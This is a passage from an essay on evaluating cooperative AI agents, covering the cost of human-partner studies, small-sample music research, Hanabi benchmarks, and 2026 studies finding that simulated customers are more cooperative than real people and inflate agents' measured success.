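These numbers are invented, but they show why a single score isn't enough. The new agent is much faster than the old one when working alone, but slower with strangers. It learns a pair's habits quickly, but has to start again with the next pair, and it recovers slowly when something changes. A company that assigns an agent to one team for a year would probably choose the new one, while a help desk that sends it to a different team every hour would do better with the old one.

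### What human partners cost

Suppose the difference between the two agents' finishing times varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 6 minutes, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula gives

(2.8 × 12 / 6)² ≈ 31 pairs.

That is about 62 people. If each day takes four hours, they will work roughly 500 hours in total, which costs about $30,000 at $60 an hour. The additional pairs and outside judges cost extra. Detecting a difference of 3 minutes would take four times as many pairs. In comparison, Chirra and colleagues say others can reproduce their experiments with two subscriptions that cost about $200 a month each.

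Most of the music studies had too few participants by this calculation. Li and colleagues studied nine violinists, Wing and colleagues two quartets, and Schober and Spiro a single pair. An experiment with nine people will usually detect an effect only if the average effect is about as large as its variation from person to person. Li and colleagues recorded 40 trials from each violinist, which gives a better estimate of how those nine people play but doesn't show how much other violinists differ. The studies' designs are worth copying with larger samples.

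AI benchmarks, by contrast, have many games but few partners. The two-player version of the Hanabi challenge has 1,000 games but only two stand-in partners, both trained on games from the same community. It precisely measures an agent's average score with those two partners, but gives little idea of how the agent would do with a third.

### Are simulated partners enough?

Simulated partners are useful for testing because they cost little, don't tire, and can be exactly the same for every agent. Researchers can also build types of partner that would be hard to recruit. The results are rough, but for many purposes getting them quickly matters more than precision.

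Simulated people are often too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customers in 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. The models gave all their information at the start, were more cooperative than people, and changed course instead of complaining when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people.

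The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score was also only weakly related to people's ratings of the agent. The human participants were paid to follow a script, so real customers might differ from the models even more.

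*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Tuning an agent with them could therefore raise its test score while making it work worse for these speakers.

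Both studies are about customers, who want something from the agent, whereas teammates also do part of the work. The problem could be smaller in a card game with few legal moves, or larger in a kitchen where people bump into each other, and finding out requires tests with real people.

A sensible compromise is to use simulated partners to discard weak agents and then test the remaining few with people. The human test should also include one or two of the discarded agents. If people work better with a discarded agent than with the one that did best with simulated partners, the simulated test measured the wrong thing.
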